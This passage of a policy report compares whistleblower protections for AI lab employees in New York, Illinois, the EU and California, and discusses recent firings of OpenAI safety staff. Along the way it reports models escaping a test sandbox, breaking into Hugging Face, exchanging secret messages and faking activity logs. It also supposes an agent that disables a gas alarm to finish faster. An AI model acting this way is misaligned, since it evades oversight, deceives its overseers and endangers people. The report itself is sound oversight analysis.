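This is the law's main weakness as a source of early warning. Suppose a tester finds in March that a model due for release in June gives useful help with nerve agents. Section 740 doesn't define "imminent", and a danger three months away may not qualify. It also doesn't specify how long a reasonable opportunity lasts. A cautious tester would tell a manager and wait, and by the time the state heard about the danger, the company would know who had raised it. If the manager replied that the launch would go ahead regardless, the tester could go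 to the authorities at once.

An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement and compensation for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which an employee could argue includes lost equity. It can also award punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. But it can make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact, which could deter someone with an honest but untested case.

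Unlike California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 does not exclude disclosures that breach trade secret confidentiality. But it does not ban contracts that silence staff, and the federal trade secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A tester who gave state officials confidential results about a danger that broke no law might win their job back and still have to defend against a trade secret suit.

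### The missing section of the RAISE Act

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains no whistleblower protections, although an early draft did.

That draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dates from March 2025. It would have protected employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of "critical harm". The draft defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. These people could have reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of such harm to the developer or the state Attorney General, even if the employer was complying with the law. A developer that retaliated would have owed each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation.

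The act became law in December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Legislators then replaced its text through a second bill, which BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* lists as signed on 27 March 2026. The new text, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), provides only that the act does not limit rights under existing law, so people who work for AI companies in New York must rely on section 740.

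Most of them lose little, because section 740 already covers contractors and has no threshold of 100 victims. But the draft would have let people report directly to the Attorney General, and it would have protected employees of a developer's contractors who reported the developer. Section 740 covers only reports about the activities of a person's own employer, so it does not protect an employee of an evaluation organisation who reports a danger in another company's model.

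The RAISE Act gives insiders more violations to report. Its duties largely match those in California's SB 53, but developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Because section 740 covers violations of any law, an accountant in a New York office who learned that the company had missed the deadline could report it with full protection.

### Illinois's general law

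Until 2025, Illinois protected only reports of legal violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* then extended protection to reports of dangers that involve no legal violation, and replaced the requirement of "reasonable cause to believe" with a "good faith belief". The amended *Whistleblower Act* protects employees who report an employer practice that they believe in good faith poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

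Good faith is an easier test to meet than reasonable belief, since it mainly concerns whether the person is honest. This could help an employee who notices odd behaviour in a training run but can't yet prove much, which is when SB 53 protects people least. A court might still doubt that anyone could honestly call a danger "specific" with very little evidence.

Illinois employees can go to a government or law enforcement agency without telling the company first. Illinois law is also stricter than New York's with employers that had mixed motives. A company in Illinois can defend itself by showing that it acted "solely" on grounds other than the report. New York's law lacks that word, so employers there have more room to argue that poor performance was the real reason.

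An employee who wins can get their job back, lost pay with interest, legal costs, up to $10,000 in damages and a further $10,000 penalty. The Attorney General can also sue, and retaliation is a misdemeanour. The fixed sums would matter little to a large AI developer, but a criminal charge might worry the manager responsible for the dismissal.

Contractors are in a more complicated position. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*, describes the law as excluding independent contractors. The statute is a little more generous than that, because it excludes a worker only if all three of these conditions hold:

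1. The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
2. The work is outside the company's usual business, or the worker does it away from all of the company's premises.
3. The worker has an independently established trade, occupation or business.

A freelance tester who works at a developer's Chicago office would probably count as an employee, since testing models is arguably part of the developer's usual business. A consultant who does the same testing from home, uses their own methods and has several clients probably would not.

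The Whistleblower Act bans company policies that prevent employees from telling the government about violations of law, but it does not ban policies that prevent them from reporting dangers that break no law.

### Illinois's frontier AI law

Illinois partly closed that gap with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act copies much of SB 53's whistleblower section, including its narrow definition of a covered employee, its 50-victim threshold and its anonymous internal channel.

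The Illinois version is weaker in two respects. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only models above the computing threshold, whereas SB 53 also lets covered employees warn about a frontier developer's smaller models. More seriously, the Illinois act provides no remedy for retaliation. It fines large developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident or follow their framework, but it lists no fine for punishing a whistleblower and creates no private right to sue. A fired safety tester would have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act.

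That would usually work, because nearly any catastrophic risk would also be a substantial and specific danger. The new section mainly adds a rule that a frontier developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any report the Whistleblower Act protects. Those reports can be about dangers far below the 50-victim threshold, whereas the equivalent rule in SB 53 covers only reports of legal violations. A safety tester in Illinois can therefore sign a new NDA knowing that it can't lawfully stop them from telling the state about a danger to 20 people, but an engineer outside the safety team doesn't have that assurance.

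Illinois's obligations on safety frameworks and independent audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An employee who saw managers skip a promised test in 2027 could not report it as a breach of an Illinois framework duty, though a false public statement about catastrophic risk would still be a violation.

The act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its exemption of covered employees' reports from the state's public records law refers to reports made under Section 30, which doesn't cover whistleblowers, when legislators presumably meant Section 20. A court might well correct the error, and other exemptions may apply, but employees shouldn't have to rely on either when deciding whether to send the state a confidential report.

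### The European Union

The EU's main whistleblower law is Directive 2019/1937. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law that meets a common minimum, so an employee in Dublin would sue under Irish law and one in Paris under French law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this protection.

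The directive protects practically anyone who learns of a breach through work. Article 4 covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work. A developer could not lawfully punish a tester for reporting it by firing the tester's husband from another team. The directive also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower, and it counts the early cancellation of a business contract as retaliation. An evaluation organisation that lost a contract because one of its staff reported the developer could therefore have a claim, which it would not have under New York or Illinois law.

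The directive's burden of proof favours the whistleblower even more than the AWPA's. Under Article 21, someone who shows that they made a report and then suffered harm does not have to prove that the report contributed to the harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had properly justified grounds. The same article protects people from liability for breaking an NDA or disclosing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

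Whistleblowers in the EU may go to the authorities without telling their employer first. Article 15 also protects them if they go public after reporting to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within the deadline, which is normally three months and at most six. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or stand little chance of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. Section 740, like SB 53, does not protect disclosures to the press.

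But all of this depends on a breach, which the directive defines as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. That definition might cover a developer that games a safety requirement while technically complying, but it doesn't cover a danger that no EU rule addresses. The gap is narrower than in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. A developer that ignores a large danger may well be breaking that rule. A smaller danger may not count as systemic, since the AI Act defines such risks partly by their ability to spread at scale. Member states can also go beyond the directive, and France's whistleblower law covers threats to the general interest even where nobody has broken a rule.

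The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has taken reports from insiders since late November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any EU language from people professionally connected to a developer. A secure inbox lets the office ask further questions without learning who the person is. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and board members among the intended users. For the tool's first eight months, people could report anonymously, but the directive did not yet protect them for reporting AI Act breaches as such. The directive now covers those reports, and it still applies if a company identifies someone who reported anonymously.

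### An employee in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. An employee in San Francisco can therefore know about a breach of the Act. The Commission's description of its whistleblower tool includes no limit on where the person reporting lives or works.

An employee in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office through its whistleblower tool, but would probably get very little protection for doing so. Member states' national laws provide the rights in the EU whistleblower directive, and a California court would normally apply California law to a firing in San Francisco. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient of protected reports, and section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers violations of American law. The federal trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to European officials, so an employee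 who uploaded internal test results to the tool could be sued in the United States.

Anonymity is therefore the employee's main defence, but in some cases there is a safer way to report the same facts. If a developer published a false safety report for both markets, a covered employee could report it to California's Attorney General as a violation of SB 53. A colleague in the company's Paris office could report it to the AI Office with the directive's full protection.

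### A danger to 20 people

Suppose a developer hires a freelance contractor to test an AI agent that will run industrial equipment. The contractor finds that the agent sometimes switches off a gas alarm to finish a task faster, and estimates that a leak could kill about 20 people living nearby. No law forbids releasing the agent. The contractor tells a manager, who refuses to delay the release. The contractor then sends the test logs to a government agency, and the developer cancels the contract.

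| Where the contractor works | Does the law protect the contractor? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes, if the contractor employs nobody | Section 740 covers individual contractors and lawful dangers, and the contractor told a manager first |
| Illinois | Only if at least one of the three conditions for exclusion does not hold | The danger qualifies, but the contractor may not count as an employee |
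| European Union | Generally no; probably yes in France | The directive covers contractors but only for breaches of EU rules; French law goes further |
| California | No, under SB 53 or section 1102.5 | SB 53 covers only employees and requires more than 50 victims; section 1102.5 requires a violation |

Section 740 in New York no longer covers the report if the contractor works for an evaluation organisation instead of directly for the developer, because the danger then comes from another company's product. The Illinois law has the same limit. The EU directive would protect a contractor at an outside organisation who had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer was breaking the AI Act, even if that belief proved wrong. It still wouldn't protect a report of danger alone, without reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach.

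## Who receives a report, and what can they do with it?

A tester at a frontier developer who finds that a model is dangerous can report it to a manager, the company's hotline, a state office, a federal agency or a congressional committee. But if the company has broken no law, only its own managers have clear authority to make it change course. Neither the companies nor the agencies have published figures on how often employees have made such reports since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

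### Inside the company

Most reports start with the employer. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 Transformer article by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, says that people usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and then try an official channel. Almost all turn to reporters or legislators only after that fails.

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Its reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit or an investigation. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, but anonymity doesn't remove that conflict of interest. Transformer also found that the policy offers few specific protections, which matters to staff who could lose large future payouts if the company fired them.

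Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in December 2025, which would make it the second major company to do so. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't answer Transformer's questions about whether they would follow. Another AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish these policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company.

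SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel only at large frontier developers. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Employees elsewhere may have had only the anonymity their company chose to promise.

Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had made no such commitment at the time of Transformer's article, and no major AI company is known to have published these figures. Without them, an employee can't tell whether reports made through a channel have ever led the company to delay a release or fix a safeguard. Even with them, a count of zero could mean either that nothing was wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. Publishing totals would take large developers little extra work, because they already have to give their directors quarterly updates on these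 reports.

Outside evaluators also need a way to report problems, and SB 53 doesn't give them one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside AI companies, proposes that they first tell a designated senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved problems would go to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. The paper concedes that reporting outside the company will be hard to establish while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators. It therefore also recommends that contracts protect evaluators who go to the authorities and exempt those reports from the confidentiality terms.

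### The split between two California offices

Under SB 53, a company reports a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. A covered employee who wants to warn the government about a catastrophic risk has to go to the Attorney General or a federal authority instead.

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version of the bill in which the Attorney General would receive the companies' incident reports. That office could have compared a company's account of an incident with an employee's. Under the final act, a company could tell OES that it had contained a problem while one of its testers told the Attorney General the opposite, and neither office would necessarily notice the contradiction. The Institute for Law & AI urges the two offices to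 work closely together.

The split can also mislead employees about which reports are protected. SB 53 doesn't list Cal OES among the recipients of protected reports, and section 1102.5 protects a report to Cal OES only if it reveals a violation of law. But Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for its reporting portal, invites members of the public as well as developers to report critical safety incidents confidentially, so an employee could easily think that using the portal was protected.

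Suppose a tester learns that a model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and reports this through the portal two days later. The company normally has 15 days to report the incident, so it may not have broken any law yet. The tester may have no protection for telling the office that handles such incidents. If the deception gave reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger, a covered employee would have been protected for sending the same message to the Attorney General.

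The Attorney General might then pass the report to OES anyway. California law directs the Attorney General to refer whistleblower hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. The appropriate agency is clear for a report of tax fraud, but there is no obvious one for a report that an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen.

Confidentiality protections for these reports are uneven. OES says people can use the portal confidentially, but the Institute for Law & AI found no legal requirement of anonymity or confidentiality for reports to either office. The older rule that the Assembly committee cited covers only the initial review of a hotline call. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law, along with companies' incident reports and internal-use risk assessments, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. An accountant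 who reports a missed deadline under section 1102.5 isn't a covered employee, so the report would need some other exemption to stay out of public view.

### What the Office of Emergency Services can do

OES can receive incident reports and risk summaries, but the Institute for Law & AI says OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The OES portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the centre as the state's hub for sharing cyber threat information and coordinating responses. The centre is a sensible place to send a report about a model that breaks into computers, but a report about biological weapons would need different experts.

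In August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, the centre was still writing its procedures for responding to reports of extreme AI risk. Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director who oversees it, told legislators that it had also been briefing developers on what they have to report. The next month, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor had ordered further safety measures in response to alarm over AI systems acting on their own.

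How OES interprets the law also matters to employees, because a company doesn't break the law by keeping quiet about an incident it has no duty to report. When OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face that summer, OES concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* agreed, explaining that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

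A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, so KQED's explanation is too simple. The exception for evaluations doesn't clearly apply either, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not trying to provoke deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an outside investigation found the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OES might still be right, because one could dispute whether this deception raised the catastrophic risk enough to be reportable. But a commentary from LawAI calls the answer "far from clear" under the California, New York and Illinois laws. An OpenAI employee who thought the company had to report the breach would have had a reasonable argument.

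### Does the Attorney General have a mandate?

The Attorney General has much more power than OES. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's transparency duties, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. The Attorney General can also subpoena documents during an investigation.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the act has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions to prompt an investigation.

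The Institute for Law & AI argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. This is true of SB 53, which protects an employee who reports a lawful danger but gives nobody the job of removing it. In many cases the Attorney General could still act, since the same report will also reveal a false statement or a breach of the company's safety framework. But the gap is serious if a company has a weak framework, follows it, says nothing false and is about to release a dangerous model.

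The Attorney General's office could try other laws, such as California's unfair competition law, which covers "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones and lets the office ask a court to stop them. Using it to block the release of an AI model would require a novel argument, and a company could contest that argument for months while the model was on the market.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has at least shown that he will ask questions without waiting for a clear violation. Mission Local reports that he announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, which OES considered too minor to report. At a conference on 30 September 2026, he said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and called this a top priority (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He may have extra leverage over OpenAI because its conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with his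 office. But the Hugging Face breach was already public, and he has not yet shown what he would do with a private warning about an unreleased model.

It is also unclear how many of his staff could evaluate such a warning. The Institute for Law & AI says that both his office and OES need access to specialist expertise.

### Federal agencies and Congress

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term, and Luskin points out that the act names no particular agencies. Luskin adds that "the Attorney General" could mean California's or the United States'. It probably means California's, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish a yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, and a California statute can't give the U.S. Attorney General that task.

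The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the most natural federal recipient for test results because it tests frontier models itself. It would almost certainly count as a federal authority, and it could understand a tester's evidence better than most agencies. But CAISI was set up to work with developers through voluntary agreements, which give it no power to seize records or stop a release, so it could have to ask the company's permission to investigate. It also has no publicly known procedure for handling an insider's report. Federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets without authority, which gives the tester some assurance that the evidence would stay private.

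Even CAISI's expertise has limits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed framework for frontier AI, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or biological and other weapons capabilities. The framework would have CAISI develop them later with the companies it measures. The framework would also base its whistleblower rules on a "severe risk" that it doesn't define. An employee and an agency could disagree about whether the same test results showed a severe danger, with no accepted method to settle it.

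Other parts of the government have relevant specialists. At the August hearing in Sacramento, a programme leader from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre in California, described a test bed that measures how much an AI system helps an attacker target energy systems. The laboratory could help an agency judge a report about cyberattacks, but it doesn't regulate AI companies.

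The Institute for Law & AI says that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers. That is accurate for dangers that haven't yet caused harm. But once a model breaks into another company, the FBI may have a crime to investigate. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face. Computer crime law generally requires intent, though, so it is hard to apply to a company whose model attacked someone without being told to. It gives the FBI even less basis to order changes before an attack.

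A congressional committee can subpoena documents from a company, but individual members can only request them. Mission Local reports that members demanded key records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach "to little avail". Congress also can't order a company to withdraw a model without passing a law.

A covered employee who tells Congress about a danger that breaks no law might not be protected, because a court might decide that a member of Congress is not a "federal authority". The AWPA would remove this doubt by naming Congress as a recipient, but it wouldn't guarantee secrecy. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so an employee who sends them confidential results has to trust their judgement about what to make public.

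### Groups that advise insiders

Private groups such as AIWI can explain the law and press companies for better policies, but they can't investigate anyone, and SB 53 doesn't protect reports to them. An employee who shares confidential test results with such a group could be breaking an NDA. Asking the group a general question is much safer, and confidential documents are usually better shown to a lawyer.

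Often the employee most needs to know whether they have "reasonable cause" for their belief, since their protection may depend on it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suggests that a government whistleblower office could include an advice body to decide whether an employee meets this standard. The paper notes that it can be hard to judge whether a system is high-risk before anyone has released or used it.

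An official opinion would help an employee more than a private group's, because the company would find it harder to argue in court that the employee's concern was baseless. But an employee who received an unfavourable opinion might abandon a warning that later proved right, so the office would need people who understood the models. The paper also recommends publicity, mandatory training for people in the industry, and enough staff and money to show potential whistleblowers that the office can act. California's existing hotline falls well short of this because it refers calls elsewhere.

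| Recipient | Does SB 53 protect a covered employee's report of a lawful catastrophic danger? | Can it demand documents? | Can it order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Yes, if the report goes to a superior or a covered colleague with power to act | It already has them | Yes |
| Office of Emergency Services | No | It receives the reports the act requires | No clear power |
| California Attorney General | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Through the courts, usually only if there is a violation |
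| CAISI | Almost certainly | It relies on voluntary cooperation | No |
| Congress | Unclear | Yes, if a committee issues a subpoena | Only by passing a law |
| Private advice groups | No | No | No |

### Reports received since January 2026

At the August 2026 hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had come into the OES portal. According to a CalMatters transcript, he replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He gave no number, and he acknowledged that the state knew about those incidents because the companies had chosen to disclose them publicly.

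Snow said OES "can receive" large developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but he didn't say whether it had received any. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. The Attorney General has not published a count of employees' reports.

An empty portal wouldn't prove that companies were hiding incidents. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly crossed the computing threshold, and most critical safety incidents involve actual harm. A lack of employee reports would be just as ambiguous, since employees might have seen nothing serious or might not have known whether they were covered.

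SB 53 requires two yearly reports from 1 January 2027, which should provide the first official figures. According to the law firm ZwillGen, OES will summarise critical safety incidents and the Attorney General will summarise reports from covered employees, both in anonymised and aggregated form. Under the statute's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, OES must send its report to the Legislature and the governor. OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

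These reports may reveal little. As Johnson (2025) wrote for CalMatters, the public won't learn from the OES report which models pose a threat. With so few companies covered, even a general description of an incident could identify the developer, which gives officials a reason to be vague. The Attorney General's report is also limited to covered employees. If an engineer outside the safety team reports that a company has violated its framework, the required figures won't include that report.

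To be useful, the Attorney General's report would have to show what happened after each kind of disclosure. A total of five disclosures could mean five investigations or five unanswered messages. The office could publish, without naming any person or company, how many disclosures it referred elsewhere, how many led to a request for documents and how long it took to respond.

### Carnegie's recommendations

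*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. It supports the act's basic approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also counts how the state triages incident information, or decides what needs attention first, among the early choices that will shape the state's work for years.

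The approach comes from the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* calls "trust but verify" a solid foundation but says the experts' recommendations fall short of international best practice on whistleblowing. Carnegie's summary of its advice concentrates on companies and evaluators and doesn't mention whistleblowers, but its point about triage applies to them too. If the Attorney General receives a tester's warning three days before a release, someone has to recognise its urgency, find an expert and decide whether to contact the company, all in less time than a company usually has to report an incident.

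The career moves of contributors to Singer and colleagues' report also illustrate how hard it may be to find that expert. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has since joined OES, which suggests that the agency is recruiting people who know frontier AI policy. But another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has gone to OpenAI.

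## Do the protections hold when an employer retaliates?

An employee who warns the government may soon be out of work, even if the warning reaches an official who understands it. A company will hardly ever admit that it is firing someone for a report. It can cite a reorganisation, a colleague's complaint or a breach of confidentiality, and can probably find something of the kind in most people's records. Since 2024, OpenAI has fired at least five people who had raised concerns about safety or security, each time giving a reason unrelated to those concerns. No court or agency is known to have ruled on any of the five dismissals.

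### Proving the real reason

Under both SB 53 and section 1102.5, an employee who shows that the report contributed to the punishment shifts most of the burden of proof to the company. Employees can show this without an admission from the company, and they usually rely on indirect evidence, such as a firing soon after the report, a change in the company's explanation, or colleagues who got only a warning for breaking the same rule. Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation in many Labor Code cases where the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, although the employer can rebut this.

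Most of the useful evidence is in the company's files. Employees typically lose access to email the day they are fired, and copying documents beforehand may breach a confidentiality agreement and give the company a second reason to fire them. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over records, but SB 53 lets companies send these disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never learn what the records showed.

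The law also has to protect the report in the first place, so an employee could prove that a warning got them fired and still lose if they told the wrong person.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people, saying he had leaked information. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a story about later firings.

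He blames his firing on a different document. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, which he said angered the company's leaders. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he claims the company told him the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". He had shared the brainstorming document six months earlier.

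Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner's account, if true, sounded like retaliation against a whistleblower, and he had seen no denial. The next month, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner is the only source for the remark about the memo. If someone at OpenAI did make it, it would be unusually good evidence, because the company would have conceded that the leak alone deserved only a warning. It could then hardly prove that it would have fired him for the leak.

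He might have lost anyway. In 2024, California law protected the memo only if he had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a violation of law, and weak security at an AI company was not clearly illegal. SB 53 might protect a similar memo today, and the AWPA would fit his case much better because it expressly covers security lapses.

### Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. These details come from a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from Demand Progress, which campaigns for such laws.

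OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She flatly denies this. Sayidali and colleagues stress that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections, but say that almost no one can prove it was retaliation.

That is fair, but the same lack of evidence means we can't rule out OpenAI's account. An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously, and it can't keep an executive who mistreats colleagues merely because she also opposed a product. OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable if the complaint came before she objected to adult mode, and hers would be if it came afterwards or if the company had tolerated similar conduct by other executives.

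Beiermeister would also have had trouble showing that California law protected her warnings. Harm to users from sexual chatbots is far from SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, and launching such a product is not in itself illegal. Her child-safety concern is closer to a legal violation. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but it doesn't generally require them to look for it, so ineffective safeguards don't necessarily break the law. A standard of substantial and specific danger, like New York's, would have given her a better argument.

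### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

The most heavily disputed case began on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that raised security concerns. The technique improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to inspect. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

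OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI found chats set to delete messages automatically. The company fired all three on 1 October.

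OpenAI has publicly explained the firings only in general terms. It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face breach (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

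The researchers have been more specific. The table gives the reason each of them says OpenAI offered in private.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The company's own investigation of the breach, and a commitment between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
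| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | It was an accident; she had asked IT to remove the access, which she once needed for recruiting, and she reported it within minutes |

Korbak says he was told the reason for his firing only verbally, before a guard took his badge and walked him out. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter denying that they had been the source for *The Information* or had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, and warned that the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access.

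Both sides' accounts are plausible. OpenAI had reason to worry about secrets that autumn, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the company's infrastructure architecture, which a safety group wouldn't obviously need. But OpenAI itself had given METR and Redwood access for six days after the breach, so an employee could easily have been unsure where approved cooperation ended.

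The deleted messages don't establish whether the researchers shared confidential information. Many people use automatic deletion for ordinary privacy, but it also destroyed what could have been the researchers' best evidence that they had shared nothing confidential.

In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who support whistleblowers, emphasize the timing of the firings. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. They say OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. This is embarrassing for the company but weak evidence of motive, since the leak investigation had begun weeks before anyone signed the accord.

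### Would the law protect them?

SB 53 did not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, whatever the researchers said in them. The act protects reports only to certain officials and certain people within the company, which excludes outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in. Section 1102.5 doesn't list evaluators either. Bullock, who works at LawAI, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He took no position on whether the firings were right.

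If Korbak is correct that he never went beyond his instructions, OpenAI's stated reason for firing him is false, but that alone wouldn't make the firing unlawful.

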